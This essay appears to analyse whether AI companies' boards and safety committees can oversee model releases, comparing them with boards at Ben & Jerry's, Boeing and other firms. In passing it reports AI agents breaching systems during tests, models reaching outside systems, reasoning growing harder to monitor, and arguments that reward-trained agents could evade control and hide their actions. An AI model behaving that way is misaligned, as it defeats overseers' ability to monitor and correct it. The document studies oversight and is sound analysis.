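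The models were still in testing, so the SSC had no release to halt. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. The dates support this argument, though Apollo benefits if companies accept it, because its business is testing models and it has since started work inside OpenAI. A committee could therefore examine every finished model carefully and still miss the year's most serious known failure.

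OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the breach. This is a sensible job for the committee, except that one of the main questions is what the committee itself knew. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour, not the directors' conduct, so their work doesn't answer that question.

Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. The report describes the SSC as having the final say over new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. So the committee presumably allowed the release of a model even more capable of hacking about six weeks after the company disclosed the breach. It may have insisted on some of Astra's new safeguards first, but neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said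 so.

### What the committee has to work with

All of the SSC's members are part-time. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and at a minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. Part-time directors can't read that much, so they depend on someone else to choose the few pages they see. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The people who want to release a model therefore help choose the evidence the committee uses to judge it.

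The committee would benefit from its own staff but does not seem to have any. Not For Private Gain reports that the OpenAI Foundation had no full-time employees of its own until March 2026. The people it is known to have hired work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's oversight. But if he sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, hiring inspectors is unlikely to be a priority.

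The Foundation can afford a small team of specialists. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and 1% of that would pay for the team. It can also borrow staff from the company for free. They would know the systems well, but they would be reviewing the work of colleagues and bosses they would later return to.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's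 board has its own lawyers.

The advantage of overlap is that directors on both boards learn about the company's plans early. A completely separate board might know even less. The best arrangement would probably give separate directors full access to the company, and OpenAI moved a little in that direction in September.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and the SSC. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre to study whether models might threaten the people who made them.

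In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts his subjective probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He argues that AI systems could automate AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which would speed up further improvements. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

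He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", for instance by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence about OpenAI's intentions. The company needed a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and it could have picked someone who rarely thought about AI risk. Instead it chose someone whose resignation in protest would be very embarrassing, especially before a share listing. In signalling theory terms, this ties OpenAI's hands a little. But a purely commercial company might have made the same choice after the Hugging Face breach, since it badly needed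 to look serious. Christiano might also be unable to explain a resignation fully, because directors normally have to keep company secrets.

Christiano, a member of the SSC, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This access may be more useful to him than one vote among many, because he can learn about a planned product or a large computing contract before it reaches the committee. Kolter has similar access, so both can now compare what managers tell the company's directors with what they tell the SSC.

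Astra was already on sale when Christiano joined, so its release is not evidence of his influence. There has been no public sign since then that he or the committee has delayed a model or attached new conditions to one, though three months is a short time in which to expect results. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his work on the committee has not yet produced anything outsiders can assess by that standard.

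### The October dismissals and the outside assessors

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they worked with outside organisations within the norms of the time. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them.

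The dismissals matter for oversight, whoever was right. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Directors need to hear from people like them to check management's account of an incident. The three dismissed employees wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the committee would depend more on executives.

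Balesni also described talking with board members and senior executives about efforts to keep models' reasoning readable. This is rare evidence that some OpenAI directors talk directly to safety researchers, although the letter doesn't name the directors. The subject is important for the SSC because Korbak had been investigating why reasoning had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. If the committee knew about that before it allowed Astra to proceed, its reasons would reveal a lot about how it weighs safety against capability.

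The letter is also a small test of the committee. Members could interview the three researchers and tell the remaining staff how to reach directors without going through a manager. They could hold the interviews privately, so the lack of a public reply doesn't prove that they ignored the letter. A direct channel to directors works only if staff know about it, and in a company of OpenAI's size the news would probably become public.

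In November, four outside organisations agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, which may give the committee a new source of information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes some of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Both assessments cover models during training, when the summer's problems began.

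OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms seem reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they make it hard to publish things an employee would mention only in conversation, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning.

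Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet that promise, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say it falls far short. For the SSC, it may matter more whether the assessors can report directly to the committee, including on findings they must leave out of the published reports. That would give directors a well-informed source that does not work for the chief executive.

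OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due in late October 2026, but there is no clear sign that OpenAI has published it. The report would be an obvious place to explain what the SSC has done with its powers.

### Anthropic's board and trustees

Anthropic's report on its mission, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), has 12 pages of the company's assessment of its own progress and at most two pages of closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

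The trustees are well placed to help with that, since they own no shares and can ask the company for information. But two pages leave little room to discuss the decisions they questioned or the evidence they asked to see. Trustees could write a general endorsement whether they had examined Anthropic's safety work closely or only read a draft of the report. A commentary would be much better evidence if it described a disagreement and how the two sides settled it.

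Most of the trust's publicly known actions are appointments. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic's announcement described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In it, Daniela Amodei said that his judgement would help the company anticipate and respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. That is a good reason to hire him as an adviser, but it has little to do with stopping a dangerous model. 杨, in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese financial news article, suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to signal sound governance before its share listing. Anthropic could have had both motives, and Bernanke might still prove a demanding trustee.

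The board has approved new versions of Anthropic's safety policy, including the one that dropped the general pledge to pause. There is almost no public record of what the board's safety and risk committee has done. According to Sharma, the prospectus describes a Frontier Red Team that studies how each model might help cyberattackers before the model is released, but management runs that check. No public evidence shows that the committee has asked for another test or disagreed with the result.

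There is also no public sign that the board or the trust has sent a Risk Report back to management. Both must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has ever needed that approval. If it hasn't, nobody can tell how the trustees would use their most direct power over a release.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR criticised the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The trust can now demand such outside reviews, but it is unclear whether the trust had any part in this one. If trustees asked for it, that would be the clearest case yet of their checking management's work.

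On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. It then told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration rather than bad goals in the model, and later retracted part of that explanation. Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. An active safety committee would have wanted to read the letter before it was sent, but it is not known whether Anthropic's committee did.

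Nathan Calvin, one of the campaigners behind Not For Private Gain's report, had listed ways in which Anthropic fell short of its ideals. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting California's SB 53, holding back Mythos and filtering out dangerous biological requests. In Mowshowitz's summary, none of these began with the board or the trust. This is only weak evidence that directors did nothing, because a chief executive defending the company has no particular reason to mention that directors had to insist on something. But it fits the rest of the public record, in which Anthropic's managers make the sacrifices and the trust's part is to choose directors.

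### Telling quiet oversight from none

A safety committee that works well may rarely refuse anything. If managers expect it to reject a model with weak safeguards, they will strengthen the safeguards before seeking approval. They may also drop a project that has no chance of being approved. The committee then approves nearly everything it sees, as does a committee that never reads its papers. Both will also keep quiet about individual models, the first to protect confidential information and the second because it has nothing to report.

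A committee's silence should therefore not change anyone's opinion of it much. Suppose an outsider thinks a committee is equally likely to be effective or idle, and that each year an effective committee has a 10% chance of doing something that becomes public, while an idle one has a 2% chance. After two silent years, the outsider should still put the probability that the committee is effective at about 46%.

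Kolter's brief testimony is much stronger evidence. If 70% of effective committees would have formally requested two delays by now, but only 10% of idle ones, his testimony should raise the estimated probability that the committee is effective from 50% to about 88%. If idle committees often request trivial delays, so that 30% of them would have requested two by now, the estimate rises only to 70%. These numbers are guesses, but they show why it matters how long the delays were and why the committee requested them.

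Developers could publish most of this without revealing secrets. A yearly table could list how many models the directors reviewed, how many they delayed and for how many days, with a sentence on what changed. A company could publish each entry a year late, when the commercial details would be stale. The most useful entries would be delays that management opposed or that let a rival launch first, because an idle committee would be very unlikely to insist on those.

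OpenAI could also show how quickly the SSC hears about problems by publishing when it first learned of the agents' messages, the June warning and the July crash in the Hugging Face case. If members learned of all three from the public announcement, the committee was not overseeing development in any useful sense. If they knew in June and asked for stronger isolation, the committee was doing its job, and the people who did not carry out the request were at fault.

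Sharma recommends recording who overrides a safeguard, and why, before the release goes ahead. Investigators could then compare the reasons managers gave at the time with the ones they gave after something went wrong. The record would also protect a careful director from blame for someone else's decision.

Outside assessors could go further and test the committee itself. With the chair's agreement, they could put a serious flaw in a mock safety report and see whether members noticed it, as airports test security by sending staff through with fake weapons. A committee that caught the flaw and demanded an explanation would show that it reads its reports. It might still not stop a real model worth billions of dollars, but a committee that missed the flaw would be very unlikely to stop one.

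## Boards and mission guardians in other industries

The record of AI developers' boards is short and patchy, but some companies in other industries have had directors with duties beyond profit for decades. The closest precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors kept their disagreements with its owner private for 20 years and then fought the owner publicly for more than four.

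### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let an independent board look after the social mission. Fried and Reiter describe an 11-member board with nine independent directors, who elected their own colleagues and could be removed only by one another. Unilever appointed the other two, including the chief executive.

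The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answered. The independent directors could therefore block certain actions but had no staff to carry out plans of their own.

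The directors seem to have had some influence. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. They objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If this account is accurate, mission guardians changed an expensive commercial decision without a public dispute.

The board and Unilever fought publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories that Israel occupied in 1967. In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that they had not approved it. Israeli law forbids sellers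 to discriminate between customers by location, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever holdings, and senators and investors attacked the company. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026) puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

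These figures probably exaggerate the harm the directors did. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and in early 2022 investors reacted badly to its failed bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company. According to Gioino, the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings. That was less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion, and other investors bought what they sold. Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The directors surely cost Unilever's investors something, but the fall in the share price doesn't show how much.

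In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end those sales had helped make them permanent. The directors sued, and that December Unilever agreed to provide $5 million for human rights groups. It later promised to spend $2 million a year on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on the farmers themselves. In 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and censoring the ice cream company's statements.

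### How the owner removed the directors

Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. This disqualified Anuradha Mittal, the chair, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

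*Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth in August. The judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

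Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may still make things difficult for Magnum, though they know what happened to their predecessors.

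The two sides also disagree about why Mittal had to leave. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's allegation that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal has sued for defamation, claiming that the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. An owner that wants to remove a guardian can usually give a reason unrelated to the mission, and that reason may be true.

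The owner could also apply pressure through funding. Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit in 2025. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Anthropic's trust also relies on the company to cover its expenses. The OpenAI Foundation is much richer, although most of its wealth is in OpenAI's shares.

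### Fried and Reiter's case for an override

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also overreach. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of how well someone has served humanity or social justice. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, only the guardians' own judgement restrains them. They may then harm investors and set back their own mission, as Fried and Reiter believe happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

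Their remedy is a shareholder override like the one Anthropic had before its listing. They expect the threat of dismissal to discourage guardians from behaving unreasonably. They think that if humanity were really in danger, most shareholders would support the guardians, or at least hesitate to remove them for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

This is plausible when everyone can see the danger, but directors will more often face a small and disputed risk. Suppose a release would add $50 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company, with a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupted the company and cost the public $10 trillion. The risk of an accident would cost shareholders $10 billion on average, leaving them about $40 billion ahead, but it would cost the public $100 billion on average. Shareholders belong to the public too, but each would bear only a tiny part of that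 loss. They would therefore have a financial reason to use the override in the kind of case that guardians are meant to handle.

Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help society much, because other developers would take the opportunities those companies gave up. That is a good objection to delaying a model that rivals can match, but it is weaker when a company is well ahead or when the danger comes from its own testing, as in the Hugging Face breach.

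The argument treats Ben & Jerry's directors as people the owner could not dismiss, so their removal complicates it. Fried and Reiter answer that former directors are challenging the bylaw changes in court and that everyone had acted for years as if the directors were secure. But if the changes stand, the independent board was less secure than its founding documents suggested. A guardian's practical strength then depends on who can rewrite the rules and who can challenge the changes in court.

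*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) was more favourable to the board. It found that the board's formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. That verdict now looks too optimistic, because Magnum changed the bylaws after the article appeared. The article's other conclusion, that the founders sealed the company's fate when they sold it, has held up better.

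### A sample of three, and companies owned by foundations

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors for the sake of a sharply conflicting mission, and two of them had a public crisis. If we count those crises as failures and assume no prior knowledge of how often such arrangements fail, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is between about 19% and 93%. Even this wide range assumes that an ice-cream maker's dispute about Israel is comparable to a dispute over the honesty of an AI company's chief executive.

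Ben & Jerry's had its arrangement for 21 years before its crisis, OpenAI has had both guardians and investors for seven years, and Anthropic has had its trust for three. Combined, they have had roughly one crisis for every 15 years of operation. Ordinary boards also have damaging public fights, so it is hard to call this rate high without comparing it with theirs.

Foundations and trusts control many more companies, some of them very successful. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and a charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey. The leaders of the foundation and the trust choose their own successors, and outside investors cannot remove them.

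Fried and Reiter deny that Hershey and Novo Nordisk are counterexamples, because both missions depend on the company's profits. Hershey's trust pays for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation funds medical research and other charitable work, so a director who gave up profit would usually hurt the mission too. They set aside Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla because those companies, though controlled by mission bodies, have no outside investors who share in the profits.

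This reply is mostly convincing, because Novo Nordisk's foundation has behaved much like an ordinary controlling shareholder. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after the foundation pressed for faster change at a business losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly. The foundation's record therefore provides little evidence of how directors behave when they must choose between profit and mission.

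But these companies suggest that self-appointed guardians don't become harmful just because nobody can dismiss them. The open-ended mission may be the larger problem. If so, a company could give its guardians a narrower job instead of letting shareholders remove them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower job than the old nonprofit board, which had to decide what would benefit humanity, and its work is easier to check.

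Hershey's history also shows the risk of relying on attorneys general. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, and argued that it did nothing for the children the trust was meant to help. California's attorney general may feel similar pressure to protect the jobs OpenAI brings to the state.

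### Whether independent directors change results

Researchers can study ordinary independent directors in thousands of companies, but simple comparisons between companies with more and fewer of them are misleading. If companies tend to appoint outsiders after a bad year, those with many outsiders will have worse results on average, even if the outsiders are helping. Successful chief executives may also gain the freedom to fill the board with friends, which would make friendly boards look good.

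*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoided much of this problem by studying companies that had to change their boards. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. New stock exchange rules soon required most of the board to be independent too. The share of companies with a majority of outside directors rose from about three-quarters in 2000 to 94% in 2005.

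Some companies already met the new standards, while others had to replace directors whether or not the companies were doing well. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* could therefore compare how results changed in the two groups. A 2007 draft describes a sample of 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, 36% of which fell short of the Act's requirements in 2000.

On average, adding outsiders made no difference to performance, but this average combined two opposite effects. Which effect a company saw depended on how hard it was for outsiders to learn about it. The researchers measured this difficulty by how many financial analysts followed the company, how far off the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the forecasts differed from one another.

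In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outside directors raised annual profit by 1.6% of assets at companies where information was easy to get and lowered it by 2.2% of assets at companies where it was hard to get. The ratio of market value to assets rose by 11% in the first group and fell by 17.8% in the second. The published article reports the same pattern.

The method has two weaknesses. Kay and Vojtech (2015) note in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* that the companies that had to change had chosen boards with few independent directors, and probably differed from the others in ways that led to that choice. The reforms also affected more than board membership. Linck, Netter and Yang studied 8,000 companies in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* and found that the Act increased directors' workload and legal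 risk. Companies that did not have to change their boards faced the same law, which reduces this second problem but does not remove it.

Profit is also the wrong measure for judging a safety director, who might lower profit by stopping a dangerous product and still have done the job well. The study is more useful as evidence that outsiders can change what a company does and may make matters worse when they know too little.

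A board has some control over information. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* used a similar rule change and found that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at the affected companies. Companies may therefore adjust what they disclose to suit their board.

Directors' other commitments also matter. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) defines a busy board as one where most outside directors hold at least three directorships. Independent but busy boards were no more likely than boards dominated by insiders to replace a chief executive after poor results. This comparison alone doesn't show that busyness was the cause, because struggling companies may attract a certain kind of director. But share prices also rose when busy outside directors left, which suggests that investors thought the companies would be better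 off without them.

Independent directors can also leave when they are most needed. *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) found that outside directors who expect poor results or bad news have reasons to resign to protect their time and reputation. A safety director who sees a disaster coming would face the same temptation.

### Product recalls and worker directors

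A product recall resembles an AI release decision more than annual profit does, because the company has to give up sales to avoid hurting people. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 listed American companies between 2002 and 2013. It compared each company's recalls before and after the number of women on its board changed. This rules out explanations based on permanent differences between companies, such as some making riskier products.

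Boards with female directors announced the most serious medical product recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction, according to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) report in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* that the improvement appeared only when a board had at least two women.

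The women may not have caused all of this. The study's method cannot rule out that companies became more careful and therefore both appointed more women and recalled products faster. The study also measured directors' sex, not their views on safety. Still, it is encouraging that the make-up of a board was associated with a decision as practical as a recall. If lone dissenters are generally easy to ignore, AI companies should appoint more than one safety director, but that is a guess based on women directors, a different kind of minority.

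Evidence from Germany suggests that directors can influence investment without holding a majority. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a rule that gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of stock corporations. In August 1994 Germany abolished the rule for many new companies but kept it for existing ones, so the researchers compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Companies with worker directors built up more capital, although economists had often predicted that such directors would discourage investment. These companies also outsourced less, and having worker directors had no clear effect on profitability.

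Worker directors knew the business from the inside, and they had colleagues throughout the company who could tell them when management's account was wrong. Most safety directors lack these advantages. An AI developer could try to provide them by letting its safety researchers elect a director. The researchers might also own shares and want a quick release, but they would be hard to mislead about a model they had tested.

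### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, promising to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The group had previously said that companies existed mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement won wide praise and gave researchers a chance to see whether a well-publicised promise changed anything.

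Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two legal scholars sceptical of such promises, asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board had not approved it. A chief executive would normally ask the board before changing a company's purpose, so most of these chief executives probably did not think that signing would change theirs.

Bebchuk and Tallarita then examined the governance documents of more than 100 listed signatories over the next two years. Companies that updated their guidelines generally did not give other groups a higher status. When shareholders asked how they would carry out the statement, most replied that it required no changes. The companies also continued to reward directors for a higher share price. The signatories could say that they had always treated people well, and the statement was too vague for anyone to prove otherwise.

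Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal examined companies' conduct rather than their documents, and found that in the years before the statement, signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in their industries. The pledge therefore did not screen out companies with poor records, which could sign as easily as those with good ones and perhaps had more to gain. The finding does not show whether signing changed their behaviour afterwards.

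Outsiders could judge an AI developer's safety commitments by whether its board approved them. Anthropic's board approved its safety policy, which makes the policy a more serious commitment than something the company's chief executive says in an interview. But the board also approved dropping the pledge to pause, so although a board vote makes a promise more deliberate, it doesn't necessarily make the promise last longer.

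### Boeing and directors' duty of oversight

Courts rarely punish directors for a bad decision, but they are less forgiving of directors who never tried to learn about the company's risks. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings.

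The doctrine had little force until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of another ice-cream maker, Blue Bell. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the lawsuit alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their main claim against the directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, did not require managers to report on it, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn had to assume at that stage that these allegations were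 true, and the case never went to trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

These rulings require a board to have a working system for learning about safety, but not to reach the right conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety, so they probably meet the most basic requirement. If shareholders ever obtained the minutes, it would matter more whether the committees received regular reports and what they did after a warning.

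A shareholder would probably need far less stock to bring this kind of claim than to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, because the 2% threshold applies only to balancing claims. But the claim would still concern harm to the company, so shareholders would have little to sue over if a model injured thousands of people and the developer escaped any loss.

Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. This failure doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented others. Comparing accident rates at companies with and without safety committees can also mislead, because companies often create these committees in response to an accident, as Boeing did. A committee may therefore be a sign of existing problems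 as well as an attempt to fix them.

### What carries over to AI companies

Other industries usually have a better chance to limit the damage after a mistake. A manufacturer can recall a heart stent, and airlines grounded the 737 MAX, although only after crashes had killed 346 people. An AI developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. Boards used to fixing problems after release may therefore be too relaxed about AI. Regulators can also take medical products and aircraft off the market, which gives cautious directors in those industries support that AI directors mostly lack.

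AI directors also have less time. The faster boards in the recall study still took about 52 days to announce a serious recall. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous. A committee that meets quarterly could miss the whole episode unless someone called a special meeting.

Boards in all these industries depend on management for technical facts, but the problem is probably worse in AI. Many analysts now follow Anthropic's shares, so by the measures Duchin and colleagues used, outsiders could easily learn about the company. But those analysts forecast revenue and can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and even the company's own researchers may not know. Boeing's engineers could trace the crashes to a particular flight-control system, but AI researchers often can't explain why a model did something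 dangerous.

Adding outside directors to an AI company's board could be useless or even harmful if they receive the same summaries as everyone else. A company that wants its board to restrain it would do better to first hire technical staff who work for the directors and can inspect models during training.
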